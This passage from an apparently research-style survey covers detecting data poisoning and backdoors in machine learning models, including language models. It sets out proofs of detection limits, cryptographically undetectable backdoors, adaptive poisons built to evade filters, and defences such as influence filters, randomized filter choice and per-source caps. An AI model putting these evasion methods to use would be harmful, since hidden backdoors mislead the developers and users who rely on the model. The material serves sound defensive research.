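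| Rule | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs | Attacker, training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% | 90% to 94% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% | 82% to 87% |

Both sides learned the easy rule but not the hard one. The attacker's models memorized most of their training examples for the hard rule but could not apply it to new inputs.

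In the second experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed for 95% accuracy, using a scale from 30 to 10,000 on which each step was roughly a factor of three. The two numbers were either equal or one step apart, so the match is only approximate. When they differed, the defender always needed more examples.

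The result also held for three published attacks, whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles and combinations of words. The attacker's accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's was always within two percentage points of it. Although these attacks can evade particular detectors, their rules were no harder to learn.

### Where would the labelled examples come from?

The defender in this argument already has thousands of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that the result concerns only how hard the rule is to learn once those examples are available. It doesn't show that a defender would notice the backdoor, find even one trigger or be able to remove the behaviour.

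Collecting the examples may be the hardest part. In the number experiment, half of all possible inputs were triggers. If only one real message in 10,000 is a trigger, a developer would have to check about a million messages to collect 100 triggers, and recognize the bad behaviour each time.

One alternative is *trigger inversion*, a search for inputs that make a suspect model misbehave. Kaneko used an existing method to propose likely triggers and labelled them by how the poisoned model behaved. The defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels for triggers of one or two strings, but about three times as many for three to eight strings. For ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave the search the exact hostile reply to look for, which a developer who has not yet discovered the backdoor would not know.

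Other tests of trigger inversion give mixed results. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two methods on four models. Both found a one-word trigger every time. For a three-word phrase, the better method succeeded in 24 to 30 of 30 runs and the other in 7 to 19. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several older methods found a one-word trigger for only some combinations of model and dataset. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, warns that such searches assume a small, consistent trigger. They can work poorly if several triggers produce the same behaviour or if the trigger looks like normal data.

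For someone filtering data before training, the premise is close to circular. The training set contains every trigger the attacker used, but the poisoned examples are not marked, and a developer who could mark them would not need to learn the rule. The theorem is more useful after an incident. If a user reports the hostile reply, the developer can search the training data for it, collect the examples that contain it and learn the rule from them. This works best when the bad behaviour is a fixed phrase.

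The theorem does not cover some of the stealthiest poisons. It requires the poisoned inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later works, and it excludes inputs the attacker optimized with knowledge of the rule. The SteganoBackdoor poisons of Xue and colleagues are optimized and never contain their trigger, so they violate both conditions. Phantom Transfer's main datasets are also outside its scope because they have no trigger rule to learn. An attacker can also bypass the labels by tampering with a model's weights or with the randomness used in training, as the known cryptographic backdoors do.

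## Arguments that a potent poison can be undetectable

The proofs that poisons leave a trace assume the defender has a clean dataset (Esfandiari and colleagues) or labelled triggers (Kaneko). The argument that poisons can be undetectable starts from a statistical limit that applies to every possible detector.

### A limit on every detector

A filter has to decide whether an example came from the clean data or from an attacker. Write $P_0$ for the probability distribution of clean examples and $P_b$ for that of poisons. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of examples:

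$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b)=\sup_A\,\lvert P_0(A)-P_b(A)\rvert .$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Let *A* be the set of examples a filter removes. The filter wrongly removes a share $P_0(A)$ of the clean examples and misses a share $1-P_b(A)$ of the poisons. Since $P_b(A)$ can exceed $P_0(A)$ by no more than the distance, the two error rates satisfy

$$P_0(A)+\big(1-P_b(A)\big)\;\ge\;1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b).$$

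If the total variation distance between the attacker's distribution and the clean one is 0.1, a filter that removes 5% of clean examples can catch at most 15% of poisons. This limit holds whether the filter is a perplexity threshold, a model judge or a person. The best possible filter removes every example that is more likely under the attacker's distribution than under the clean one, but a developer would have to know both distributions to build it.

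The limit applies to the sum of the missed-poison and false-alarm rates because a detector that flags everything never misses a poison. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers test almost all backdoor defences only on backdoored models and don't report how often the defences flag clean ones.

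### Small differences add up

Suppose half of all clean answers contain a comma and 55% of an attacker's answers do, with no other difference between them. The distance between the clean and poisoned answers is then 0.05. A filter that removes every answer with a comma catches 55% of the poisons and discards half of the clean data, which is barely better than removing answers at random.

A count over the whole dataset is far more informative. In a clean set of 40,000 answers, about 20,000 contain a comma, with a standard deviation of 100. If half of the answers are poisons, the expected number is 21,000. A developer who sets the threshold at 20,500 will be wrong less than once in a million times, but still can't tell which answers are poisons.

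Counting commas across the dataset works much less well when poisons are rare. If 1% of the answers are poisons, they add only about 20 commas, a fifth of a standard deviation, and the false positive and false negative rates of any test must add up to at least about 92%. To make the gap as clear as before, the dataset would have to grow to 100 million answers. The developer also has to know to count commas, and how many commas clean data contain. The Phantom Transfer data fit this pattern, since a classifier got little information from single answers, while an average over a wholly poisoned dataset often revealed the topic.

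Pichler and colleagues derive a general limit. If each of *N* examples is independently a poison with probability γ, the two error rates of any test on the whole dataset add up to at least

$$1-\gamma N\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b).$$

Here γ*N* is the expected number of poisons. With ten poisons at a distance of 0.02, the errors add up to at least 0.8, even for a detector that knows both distributions exactly.

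### No detector works against every backdoor

Real developers don't know the attacker's distribution. The main theorem of Pichler and colleagues concerns a detector that is given the training data and the exact clean distribution, but no information about the attack. This is still more information than any real filter has. The detector must work for every clean distribution and for every attack whose distance from the clean data is at least 1 − β, where β is a small number above zero.

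If there are infinitely many possible examples, every such detector does no better than a coin flip on some combination of clean data and attack, however large the dataset. If there are finitely many, the number of training examples the detector needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples. For an average error of 10% and β = 0.001, the minimum is about 10 training examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and about a billion for Adult, a set of census records. For images of the size in CIFAR-10, it is about 10<sup>3697</sup>.

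The proof relies on repeated examples being rare. Suppose clean data are equally likely to be any of a trillion examples. The attacker secretly picks a billion of them at random and draws all the poisons from that list. The distance between the clean and poison distributions is 0.999, so a detector with the list would spot the attack almost at once. Without the list, the only clue is that examples repeat slightly more often than in clean data, and among 1,000 poisons the chance of even one repeat is about 1 in 2,000. No detector can therefore do noticeably better than guessing when averaged over all possible lists, so for each detector there must be at least one list on which it does not.

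But these poisons are ordinary clean examples, and training on them would do no harm. The theorem does not require the attack to work. It limits detectors that must recognize every difference from clean data, including harmless ones, whereas a developer needs to detect only harmful differences.

Pichler and colleagues also give a small example in which the attack does have an effect. The detector measures 150 points along one fixed direction and tests whether the values look normal. The attacker knows the direction, so they shift about half of the points and swap their labels without changing the distribution of those values. The classifier's decision boundary moves, but the values still pass the test. A test along another direction might well have detected the attack.

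They conclude that detection requires some assumption about the clean data or the attack. Some assumptions are enough to make detection possible. For instance, if poisons never overlap with clean data, a detector with access to the clean distribution only has to flag examples that clean data could not contain.

### Planted features and natural ones

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* by asking what makes a feature a backdoor. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A model trained on these images was biased toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hat worked as a trigger even though photographs of cats in hats are plausible and these were correctly labelled.

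Such triggers also exist without an attacker. Adding a small tennis ball to an image can make models trained on ordinary ImageNet data answer "tennis ball". Earlier researchers found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes models more likely to answer "deer". By most definitions the ball and the antlers are backdoors, even though the training images responsible are all genuine.

These demonstrations don't amount to a proof. A developer who knew how often cats wear hats could notice that the dataset had too many cats in hats. But the developer would then be relying on an assumption about clean data, and the argument is only that a defence needs one. Khaddaj and colleagues find such an assumption in each family of defences they examine. Embedding filters rely on poisons being separate from clean data, and the adaptive images of Qi and colleagues avoid that separation. Some defences rely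 on the trigger being small, so a hat violates their assumption. Others rely on poisons not helping a model classify clean examples, but correctly labelled poisons may help.

### A sincere opinion and a faked one

Poisoned text can be even harder to detect, because it can be identical to clean text. For example, one contributor to an instruction dataset might dislike a politician and write ten critical answers, while another with no opinion is paid to submit the same ten answers to shift the model. Only the second set is poison, because only the second contributor intended to change the model. The distance between the two sets is zero, so the false positive and false negative rates of any filter that uses only the text add up to at least 1.

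A filter therefore can't detect a contributor's motive. It might detect the effect the answers would have on the model, but that effect is the same for both contributors. A developer who wants neutral answers about politicians should remove both sets, and the ChatGPT grading that Yan and colleagues used would give both low scores. However, the filter also removes honest opinions.

Another developer may want the data to reflect what contributors think. For that developer the sincere answers are fine, but the paid ones make an opinion look more common than it is. Measuring the excess requires knowing how common the opinion should be, which can't be learned from the dataset alone. The developer could use payment records, account histories and submission times to tell the two contributors apart, but that evidence isn't in the text.

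If intent is part of what makes something a poison, some poisons are trivially undetectable from their content, because a malicious contributor and an innocent one can submit the same data. Better filters won't change that. For most developers the effect matters more than the intent, and the same data has the same effect whoever submits it.

### Treating the backdoor as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues take the same way out and define the target of detection by its effect. They assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature φ, such as the presence of a red square, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with that feature when exactly *k* other examples with it are in the training set. The output measures how firmly the model gives the example's label. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

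$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

A working backdoor must be a strong feature at some number of poisons. A model trained without the poisons does not respond to the trigger, but one trained on all of them does, so the output must rise quickly somewhere in between. If a natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's, and a defence would have no basis for distinguishing the attacker's.

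To find the strongest feature in a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They then estimated how much each training image affected the models' output on every other image, and searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another. In most settings they removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups.

The eight attacks tested had poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. Before filtering, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 11% and 76%. Afterwards it was between 83% and 85%, within a point of the accuracy on clean images. Accuracy on clean images had dropped by about 1.5 to 3.5 points.

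One attack, with 5% poison, violated the assumption at first. Half of the dataset already held so many poisons that adding one more made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. This measure separated poisons from clean images with an AUC of only 0.61. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUC to 0.99. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisons, which a developer wouldn't know.

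An attacker who knows this filter can make a backdoor slightly weaker than the strongest natural feature. The filter might then remove natural examples instead, such as pictures of a rare dog breed, which quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed. The assumption therefore limits an undetected backdoor to about the strength of the strongest natural feature. The assumption doesn't suit an attack as thinly spread as Phantom Transfer.

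### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Cryptographers have proved much stronger results about undetectability, but these results assume attackers who do more than contribute data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) imagines a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company wants to be able to turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few insignificant digits of the application.

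The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody without the secret key can forge one in a realistic amount of time. The attacker adds a signature check to the finished classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's normal answer if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Someone who reads the weights may still notice the signature check.

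The second construction is hard to detect even for a defender who has the weights and the training data. It applies to *random feature* models, which pass the input through a layer of random weights and then learn only how to combine the results. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret direction built into it. Adding that direction to an input flips the sign of every feature and so reverses the classification. Distinguishing these weights from properly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training algorithm, and tampers only with the random number generator.

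Anyone who sees one input both before and after the attacker changes it can recover this backdoor's secret by subtracting one version from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that people without the secret can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as good as the attacker's, so the backdoor gives the attacker no real advantage.

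*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any training method, provided that the supplier obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand its code, and a company might do this to protect its intellectual property. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell a backdoored obfuscated network from an honest one, and seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help anyone copy it. For language models, whose inputs have no insignificant digits to alter, the trigger is a message hidden in ordinary-looking text (steganography). The construction is purely theoretical and depends on the honest network being obfuscated too.

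### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot find

All of these constructions would fail against a defender with unlimited computing power. The one by Bogdanov and colleagues would not. It applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into a much smaller number *m*.
- The later layers never stretch or shrink differences by very much.
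- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The attacker picks a random list *z* of *n* entries, each +1 or −1, and then draws the matrix *A* at random from those for which *Az* is extremely small. Adding *z* to any input *x* changes almost nothing after the first layer, because *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* and *Az* is tiny. The attacker can therefore produce two different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. This is a narrower power than choosing the network's answer, but it could help something harmful pass as harmless.

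A random matrix of this shape almost certainly has such lists, but finding one takes an unrealistic amount of computation. The attacker avoids the search by choosing the list before the matrix. A defender with unlimited computing power could find a list, but this would not be evidence of tampering, because an honest matrix almost certainly has one too.

The backdoored network is nearly indistinguishable from an honest one, with a total variation distance between them of about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Suppose the matrix compresses a million numbers to 100. The squares of an honest matrix's entries add up to 100 million on average, and those of a backdoored one to about 100 less. The total varies by chance by around 14,000, so checking it is almost useless as a test, and no other test can do much better.

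| Construction | What the attacker controls | Who can't detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | Anyone who can only send it inputs and see its answers |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The random numbers used in training | Anyone with realistic computing power, even with the weights and data |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The finished model, before obfuscation | Anyone with realistic computing power, even with the weights |
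| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random numbers for the first layer | Anyone at all, apart from a tiny remaining advantage |

None of these attackers needs to write a training example. When they tamper with random numbers, the training data are exactly what an honest developer would have used, so a data filter has nothing to detect. Someone who contributes to an instruction dataset can't tamper with the random numbers or change the weights, because the developer controls both.

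Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suspected that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, because spectral filters had worked against such backdoors. That evidence is weaker now that Qi and colleagues have got past the same filters. Kaneko's theorem is a better reason to expect detectability, although it covers only rules that a model learns from labels.

### Catching a trigger in use

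A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still notice when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a function *f* from a known class, and a trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker replaces *f* with another function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered one with the trigger, and must say which.

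The trigger has to be random. If an attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could start from a function that already had an odd exception and remove that exception, and nothing would distinguish the original from the altered version.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − *d*ε, up to a constant factor, where *d* is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender uses a small sample of the suspect function's own answers to predict its answer on the suspect input, repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the altered answers are rare, most samples contain none of them, so the vote usually gives the original answer. A mismatch between the vote and the function's actual answer then exposes the trigger. Rarer triggers are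 therefore easier to catch in use, even when they are too rare for ordinary testing to find.

Whether a defender can detect a poison changes when computation is limited. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class, an efficient defence exists too. If obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, because an attacker can hide the changed output in a program that nobody can read. Defence is sometimes much easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count the conditions the tree checked before it gave its output, since a rare exception requires a long chain of conditions.

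The guarantee doesn't transfer easily to language models. Large networks have a very large VC dimension, so ε would have to be very small. A planted opinion about a well-known politician also would not count as rare, because it changes the answers to too many ordinary questions.

### Two claims that sound alike

The claim that every filter has a potent poison that passes it is much weaker than the claim that a single potent poison passes every filter. Similarly, every move in rock–paper–scissors loses to some other move, but no move beats all the others.

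Adaptive attacks support the first claim. Koh and colleagues built poisons to evade five particular filters, and Qi and colleagues built poisons to evade four. In each case, a different filter did better or might have done better. An attacker who sees the filter before choosing the poisons only needs to evade that filter. The second claim would matter even to a developer whose filter no attacker had seen.

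Pichler and colleagues prove a version of the first claim that leaves out potency. Their proof gives the slightly stronger result that if the attacker draws the secret list at random, without knowing the filter, every filter does about as badly as guessing on average. A detector that holds a copy of the particular list used would still catch it. Whether harmful poisons could hide the same way in real training data is an open question.

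### Why a potent dataset must differ from a clean one

For poisoned data, the second claim is false if "every filter" includes every possible test of the dataset. One such test is to train a model on the data and see whether it does what the attacker wants. Suppose this happens with probability $q_1$ after training on a poisoned dataset and $q_0$ after training on a clean one. Since training and checking together make up a detector, the limit on detectors applies:

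$$q_1-q_0\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(\text{clean dataset},\text{poisoned dataset})\;\le\;\gamma N\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b).$$

If no test could tell the clean dataset from the poisoned one, the poisons could not reliably change the model. Bogdanov and colleagues' result is consistent with this, because their attacker barely changes which models training produces and gains only knowledge of a weakness that models trained without the attack also have.

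The second inequality, which assumes that the examples are independent, may guarantee only a slight difference between poisons and clean examples. If 250 poisons raise the chance of a working backdoor from zero to 90%, the distance between a poison and a clean example must be at least 0.9/250, or 0.0036. Some per-example filter must therefore have a true positive rate at least 0.36 percentage points above its false positive rate. A filter that only met this minimum would be useless, and the argument doesn't guarantee a better one.

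Potency is therefore fundamentally in tension with perfect stealth for a whole dataset. Each poisoned example can still be almost indistinguishable from a clean one if the attacker uses enough of them, and a developer may not find the right test. For a backdoor, the test described above requires the trigger, and a developer who doesn't know it could train a hundred models and see nothing wrong. The developer also needs to know how a model trained on clean data would behave. The cryptographic results show that a difference can exist but be too hard to compute, though only for tampered models, not for poisoned data.

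### Four different tasks

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using "detection" for several different tasks. The easiest is often recognizing that a dataset contains poisons, because small differences add up across examples. In the comma example, recognizing such a dataset was nearly certain when half of the answers were poisons.

Finding the individual poisons is harder, because adding more data of the same kind doesn't make any single one more distinctive. In that example, even the best possible filter would remove almost as large a share of the clean answers as of the poisons, so a developer could reject the whole dataset but couldn't remove only the poisons.

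Reconstructing a backdoor's trigger is a separate problem from detecting the backdoor. With the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, a defender who reads the weights may find the signature check and still be unable to produce a single working trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power could find a working trigger for the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, but still not know whether anyone had tampered with the network.

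A defender may be able to remove a backdoor's effect without knowing whether the backdoor exists. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the model's answers over several copies of each input, each with different random noise added. This weakens any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

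In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, further training on clean data nearly eliminated a backdoor that came from poisoned instruction data. But this defence can fail completely against an attacker who supplies the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights.

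## How filters should be designed when the attacker knows them

An attacker who knows a filter's exact rule can usually find a poison that passes it. A developer can still choose a rule that few potent poisons can pass, keep part of the rule secret, or limit the harm from poisons that get through.

### Measure what the attack needs

Filters could detect early backdoors by their rare words, but attackers could easily evade these filters because a backdoor doesn't need rare words. A better filter measures something the attacker can't remove without weakening the poison. The most direct thing to measure is each example's effect on the trained model.

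The influence functions that Koh and colleagues used in their attack estimate this effect. For a training example *z* and a test case *t*, the score is

$$I(z,t)=-\nabla\ell(t)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z),$$

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the model's loss on an example and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. A score far from zero means that giving *z* more weight in training would noticeably change the model's loss on *t*.

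Koh and Liang showed in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) that both defenders and attackers can use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's predictions. In one test, they traced a model's errors about children to the records of four children in a set of patient data, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next record. They also used influence functions to attack an image classifier, flipping its prediction on 77% of 591 test images by slightly altering two training images for each test image.

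The method now works on language models with billions of parameters, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) showed by using it to find and suppress toxic training text. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, applied it to poisons. They fine-tuned nine models to summarize documents, using datasets in which some summaries had a reversed sentiment, toxic language, a false fact or a slanted portrayal of some group. Their filter ranks examples by their influence on clean documents, checks the most influential fifth for these four problems, and removes any that have one. When 10% of the data was poison, that fifth contained 71% to 86% of the poisons, depending on the model and the attack.

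To test an attacker who knows the filter, Thota and Nilizadeh built datasets in which a third of the poisons had high influence, a third medium and a third low. The reported true positive rate fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. Both figures are probably shares of the poisons that reached the filter's second step, because the filter only removes examples from the top fifth by influence, which contained too few poisons for either figure to be a share of the total. If only a third of the adaptive poisons reached that step, the filter removed about a quarter of all the adaptive poisons.

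Missed poisons matter less with an influence filter than with other filters, because the ones it misses should be the weakest. Testing this would require training a new model on the data the filter kept. Thota and Nilizadeh retrained after filtering ordinary poisons, and the bad behaviour disappeared. For adaptive poisons, they report only a repair of the poisoned model, which takes less compute than retraining. They give its success rate as 89.2% in one place and 78% to 82% in another.

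Backdoors are harder for this kind of filter to catch because it has to measure influence on a particular behaviour. A backdoor hardly changes a model's answers to clean inputs, and those are all a developer can measure without knowing the trigger. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) starts from a prompt that already sets off the bad behaviour. Its method, which uses the model's internal representations, found nearly all the poisons in a set of 5,000 instruction examples, of which 5% were poisoned. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly because the poisons closely resembled the clean examples. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), influence functions found poisons well when there was one trigger but lost accuracy as the number of trigger types grew, while a simple comparison of representations remained more accurate. These tools are better suited to investigating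 an incident, when a prompt that triggers the behaviour is known, than to screening new data.

An attacker can also use influence methods. *Pick Your Poison: Learning to Select Poison Sets* (2026), which is unrelated to Lukas and Kerschbaum's similarly named paper, draws on them to choose stronger sets of poisons for language models. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) warns that influence scores can be manipulated too. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang and Deng (2024) studied data sellers whose pay depends on such scores, and found attacks that raised the payments by 185% to 643%. A poisoner wants low scores, so these attacks don't transfer directly. But an attacker who could raise the scores of harmless examples might fill the top fifth with them and push the poisons out of it. According to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*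 (2026), researchers have rarely considered participants who manipulate the scores.

### Gradients that are hard to disguise

The gradient filter of Zhao and colleagues measures how evenly an example's gradient is spread, and its score depends little on the gradient's strength. An attacker therefore can't get past the filter just by making each poison weaker. The filter is also fast enough for routine use. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, so a dataset the size of Alpaca would take between 17 and 43 minutes.

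Zhao and colleagues tested the filter against an attacker who diluted the poisons with ordinary text to make their gradients look more normal. The filter still caught every poison, but every poisoned answer ended with the same malicious link, which probably dominated the gradient. They point out that a stronger attacker would optimize the poisons directly against the filter's score, and they leave that attack to future work. They also ran the filter on data with no poisons, which few researchers do. It removed 10.6% of one dataset and less than 1% of each of the other three.

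The image filter of Yang and colleagues, which drops examples with isolated gradients, cut one attack's success from 45% to 1% but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.0% to 90.3%. To evade it, an attacker would need potent poisons whose gradients stay close together throughout training. Crowding poisons together also defeats a nearest-neighbour filter, but it is much harder here because the gradients keep changing. Yang and colleagues expect such an attack to require too much computation and possibly be weaker, but they didn't test it.

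### BayesClean: judging errors by the model's uncertainty

The defence TRIM, which drops the worst-fitting points, can backfire once poisons have shifted the model, and it requires a rough estimate of how many points to remove. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed BayesClean to avoid both problems in regression.

BayesClean fits a Bayesian linear model, which gives each input *x* a predicted value and a variance:

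$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}+x^{\top}\Sigma\,x .$$

The first term is the estimated noise in the data, and the second is the uncertainty about the model's weights. Together they define a band around the prediction. BayesClean keeps the points inside the band, flags those just outside it for inspection and rejects those further out. In the experiments it removed the flagged points too. The band was the same number of standard deviations wide for every dataset and poisoning rate.

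If many points don't follow the clean pattern, the noise estimate rises and the band widens. This helps the filter keep clean points that now lie far from the shifted line. In a toy example, TRIM began to miss poisons when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given the exact number of poisons. BayesClean still filtered them out at 30%.

On four real datasets, BayesClean did better than most other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the data was poison, including when the poisons were stealthy. At lower rates it did about as well as they did. Neural networks were harder to protect than linear models. A defence that used a small trusted dataset also did well on three of the four datasets, so trusted data may be a good alternative to modelling uncertainty.

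The attacker in these tests didn't know about BayesClean. An attacker who did could put poisons just inside the band, and if those poisons widened the band, later ones could go further out. BayesClean's advantage appears at poisoning rates that an attacker on instruction data would rarely reach. The method also relies on each example having a single number as its answer, so language models would need some other measure of uncertainty.

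### Attention to retrieved documents

The best-tested filter based on what an attack needs is the one in *Through the Stealth Lens*, which screens retrieved documents instead of training data. It relies on the idea that one false passage among ten can change a chatbot's answer only if the chatbot gives it unusual weight. The filter adds up the attention each passage receives from the words of the answer. If the totals are very uneven, it removes the passage with the highest total and repeats the check.

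Attacks not designed to evade this filter succeeded about 5% to 7% of the time on average with it in place, and up to 88% of the time in the worst case without it. Adaptive attackers raised the success rate against the filter to about 22%, or 35% at best, by searching for wording that still produced the false answer but drew attention more evenly. The search took up to five hours per question, and the researchers tried only 20 questions per dataset, mostly ones where an ordinary attack had already worked.

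The filter can miss false passages when they make up most of the retrieved set, because they share the attention and none stands out. When only one or two true passages contain the answer, it may remove those instead. Training data poses a further problem, because a fine-tuned model's answer comes from thousands of examples that are no longer in its input, rather than from ten passages that a developer can compare.

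### Keep something from the attacker

Keeping a filter's threshold secret can make an attacker submit weaker poisons. Suppose a filter removes every example that scores above a threshold, and a poison's potency equals its score. If the attacker knows that the threshold is 75, they submit poisons that score 75. If they know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100, a poison that scores 75 gets through half of the time, for an average potency of 37.5, while one that scores 50 always gets through. The attacker does best with 50, so secrecy cuts the potency by a third even though the average threshold is still 75.

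This advantage disappears quickly if the attacker gets feedback. Six yes-or-no answers can narrow a 50-point range to less than one point. A company that pays contributors only for the examples it accepts gives them such answers every time it pays.

A developer can also choose the filter at random after the data has arrived. The table gives invented attack success rates for two filters and two kinds of poison.

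| | Developer uses filter A | Developer uses filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons built to pass A | 80% | 10% |
| Poisons built to pass B | 10% | 60% |

If the attacker knows whether the developer will use A or B, the developer does better with B, and the attack succeeds 60% of the time. If the developer instead picks at random, using A with probability 5/12 and B with probability 7/12, each kind of poison succeeds about 39% of the time. Knowing these probabilities doesn't help the attacker, so the developer only has to keep the result of the draw secret, and only until training starts.

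The case for randomizing weakens if some poisons can pass both filters. If a third kind of poison succeeded 50% of the time against either filter, no choice of probabilities could bring its success rate below 50%. Some poisons have passed several filters they weren't built for, including those of Furukawa and Oprea and the stealthy regression attack of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues.

Running both filters is normally at least as safe as choosing one at random, because a poison then has to pass both. Randomizing makes sense when running every filter would take too much computing power or remove too much clean data.

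A developer might also vary the tokenizer. SteganoBackdoor's poisons mostly failed on models with an unexpected tokenizer, but those models differed in other ways too. A developer who fine-tunes a public model can't easily replace its tokenizer, though they could split some words differently at random during training. The SteganoBackdoor experiments don't show whether that would stop the attack. Paraphrasing the data also changes the tokens, but it only partly weakened Phantom Transfer.

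### Combine filters that limit different things

With two filters, the attacker has to find poisons that pass both. Suppose a poison's potency is *a* + *b*, where *a* is how strange its text is and *b* is how wrong its label is, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A text filter that limits *a* to 1 still allows a potency of 11, and so does a label filter that limits *b* to 1. Together they allow only 2. But if the second filter instead limited *a* to 2, it would add nothing, and the attacker could still reach 11.

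Multiplying the filters' miss rates is therefore misleading. If two filters each miss 20% of known poisons, 4% will pass both only if the misses are independent, and an attacker who knows both filters will look for poisons that both miss.

*Through the Stealth Lens* gives some evidence that different mechanisms combine well. It adds an attention filter to a defence that gets a separate answer from each passage and then compares the keywords. In all 18 comparisons, the combination gave more correct answers under attack, and fewer successful attacks, than the keyword defence alone. For training data, the most promising pair may be an embedding filter and a check that labels match the content.

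Each added filter also removes clean data. Five filters that each remove 5% of clean examples will together remove about 23% if their mistakes are independent. To keep the total near 5%, the developer would have to set each filter to remove only about 1%, which makes each one easier for poisoned examples to pass. Adding a filter that catches mostly the same poisons as the others can therefore weaken the whole system, because the others must be loosened to make room for it.

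Some developers reduce false positives by removing an example only if it fails two checks. Thota and Nilizadeh's filter, for example, removes only influential examples that also fail a content check. Requiring both failures makes the feasible set larger, because a poison has to pass only one of the checks. Widening the first step from the most influential fifth of examples to the most influential half would have included 87% to 95% of the poisons, but with three times as many false positives.

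A developer can also combine a data filter with a test of the finished model. Thota and Nilizadeh altered the opening sentences of documents and measured how often these sentences then dropped out of the summaries. Clean models averaged 3.0 on their scale. Models trained on the mixed-influence poisons averaged 8.1, just above the alarm threshold of 7.5, so the test detected poisoning that the data filter had struggled to catch. However, the test is specific to summarization and would be unlikely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger it didn't include.

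### Cap each source and keep records

A developer can limit an attacker's influence by capping the amount of data accepted from each source, which doesn't require recognizing any poisons. This works even when the poisons are identical to honest contributions, so no filter can detect them from the text.

The cap on each source should be a number of examples rather than a percentage. A 1% cap allows 520 examples in a dataset of 52,000 but 100,000 in one of 10 million. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every size they tested, so a percentage cap gets weaker as the dataset grows. With a cap of 50 examples, an attacker would need at least five sources to supply 250 poisons.

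Five sources may not be hard to get. One person can open many accounts, and Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, which attackers could infiltrate. The cap is therefore only as reliable as the checks on contributors' identities. It also excludes useful data from honest people who contribute a lot. But it would make attacks that need a large share of the dataset, such as Phantom Transfer, much harder.

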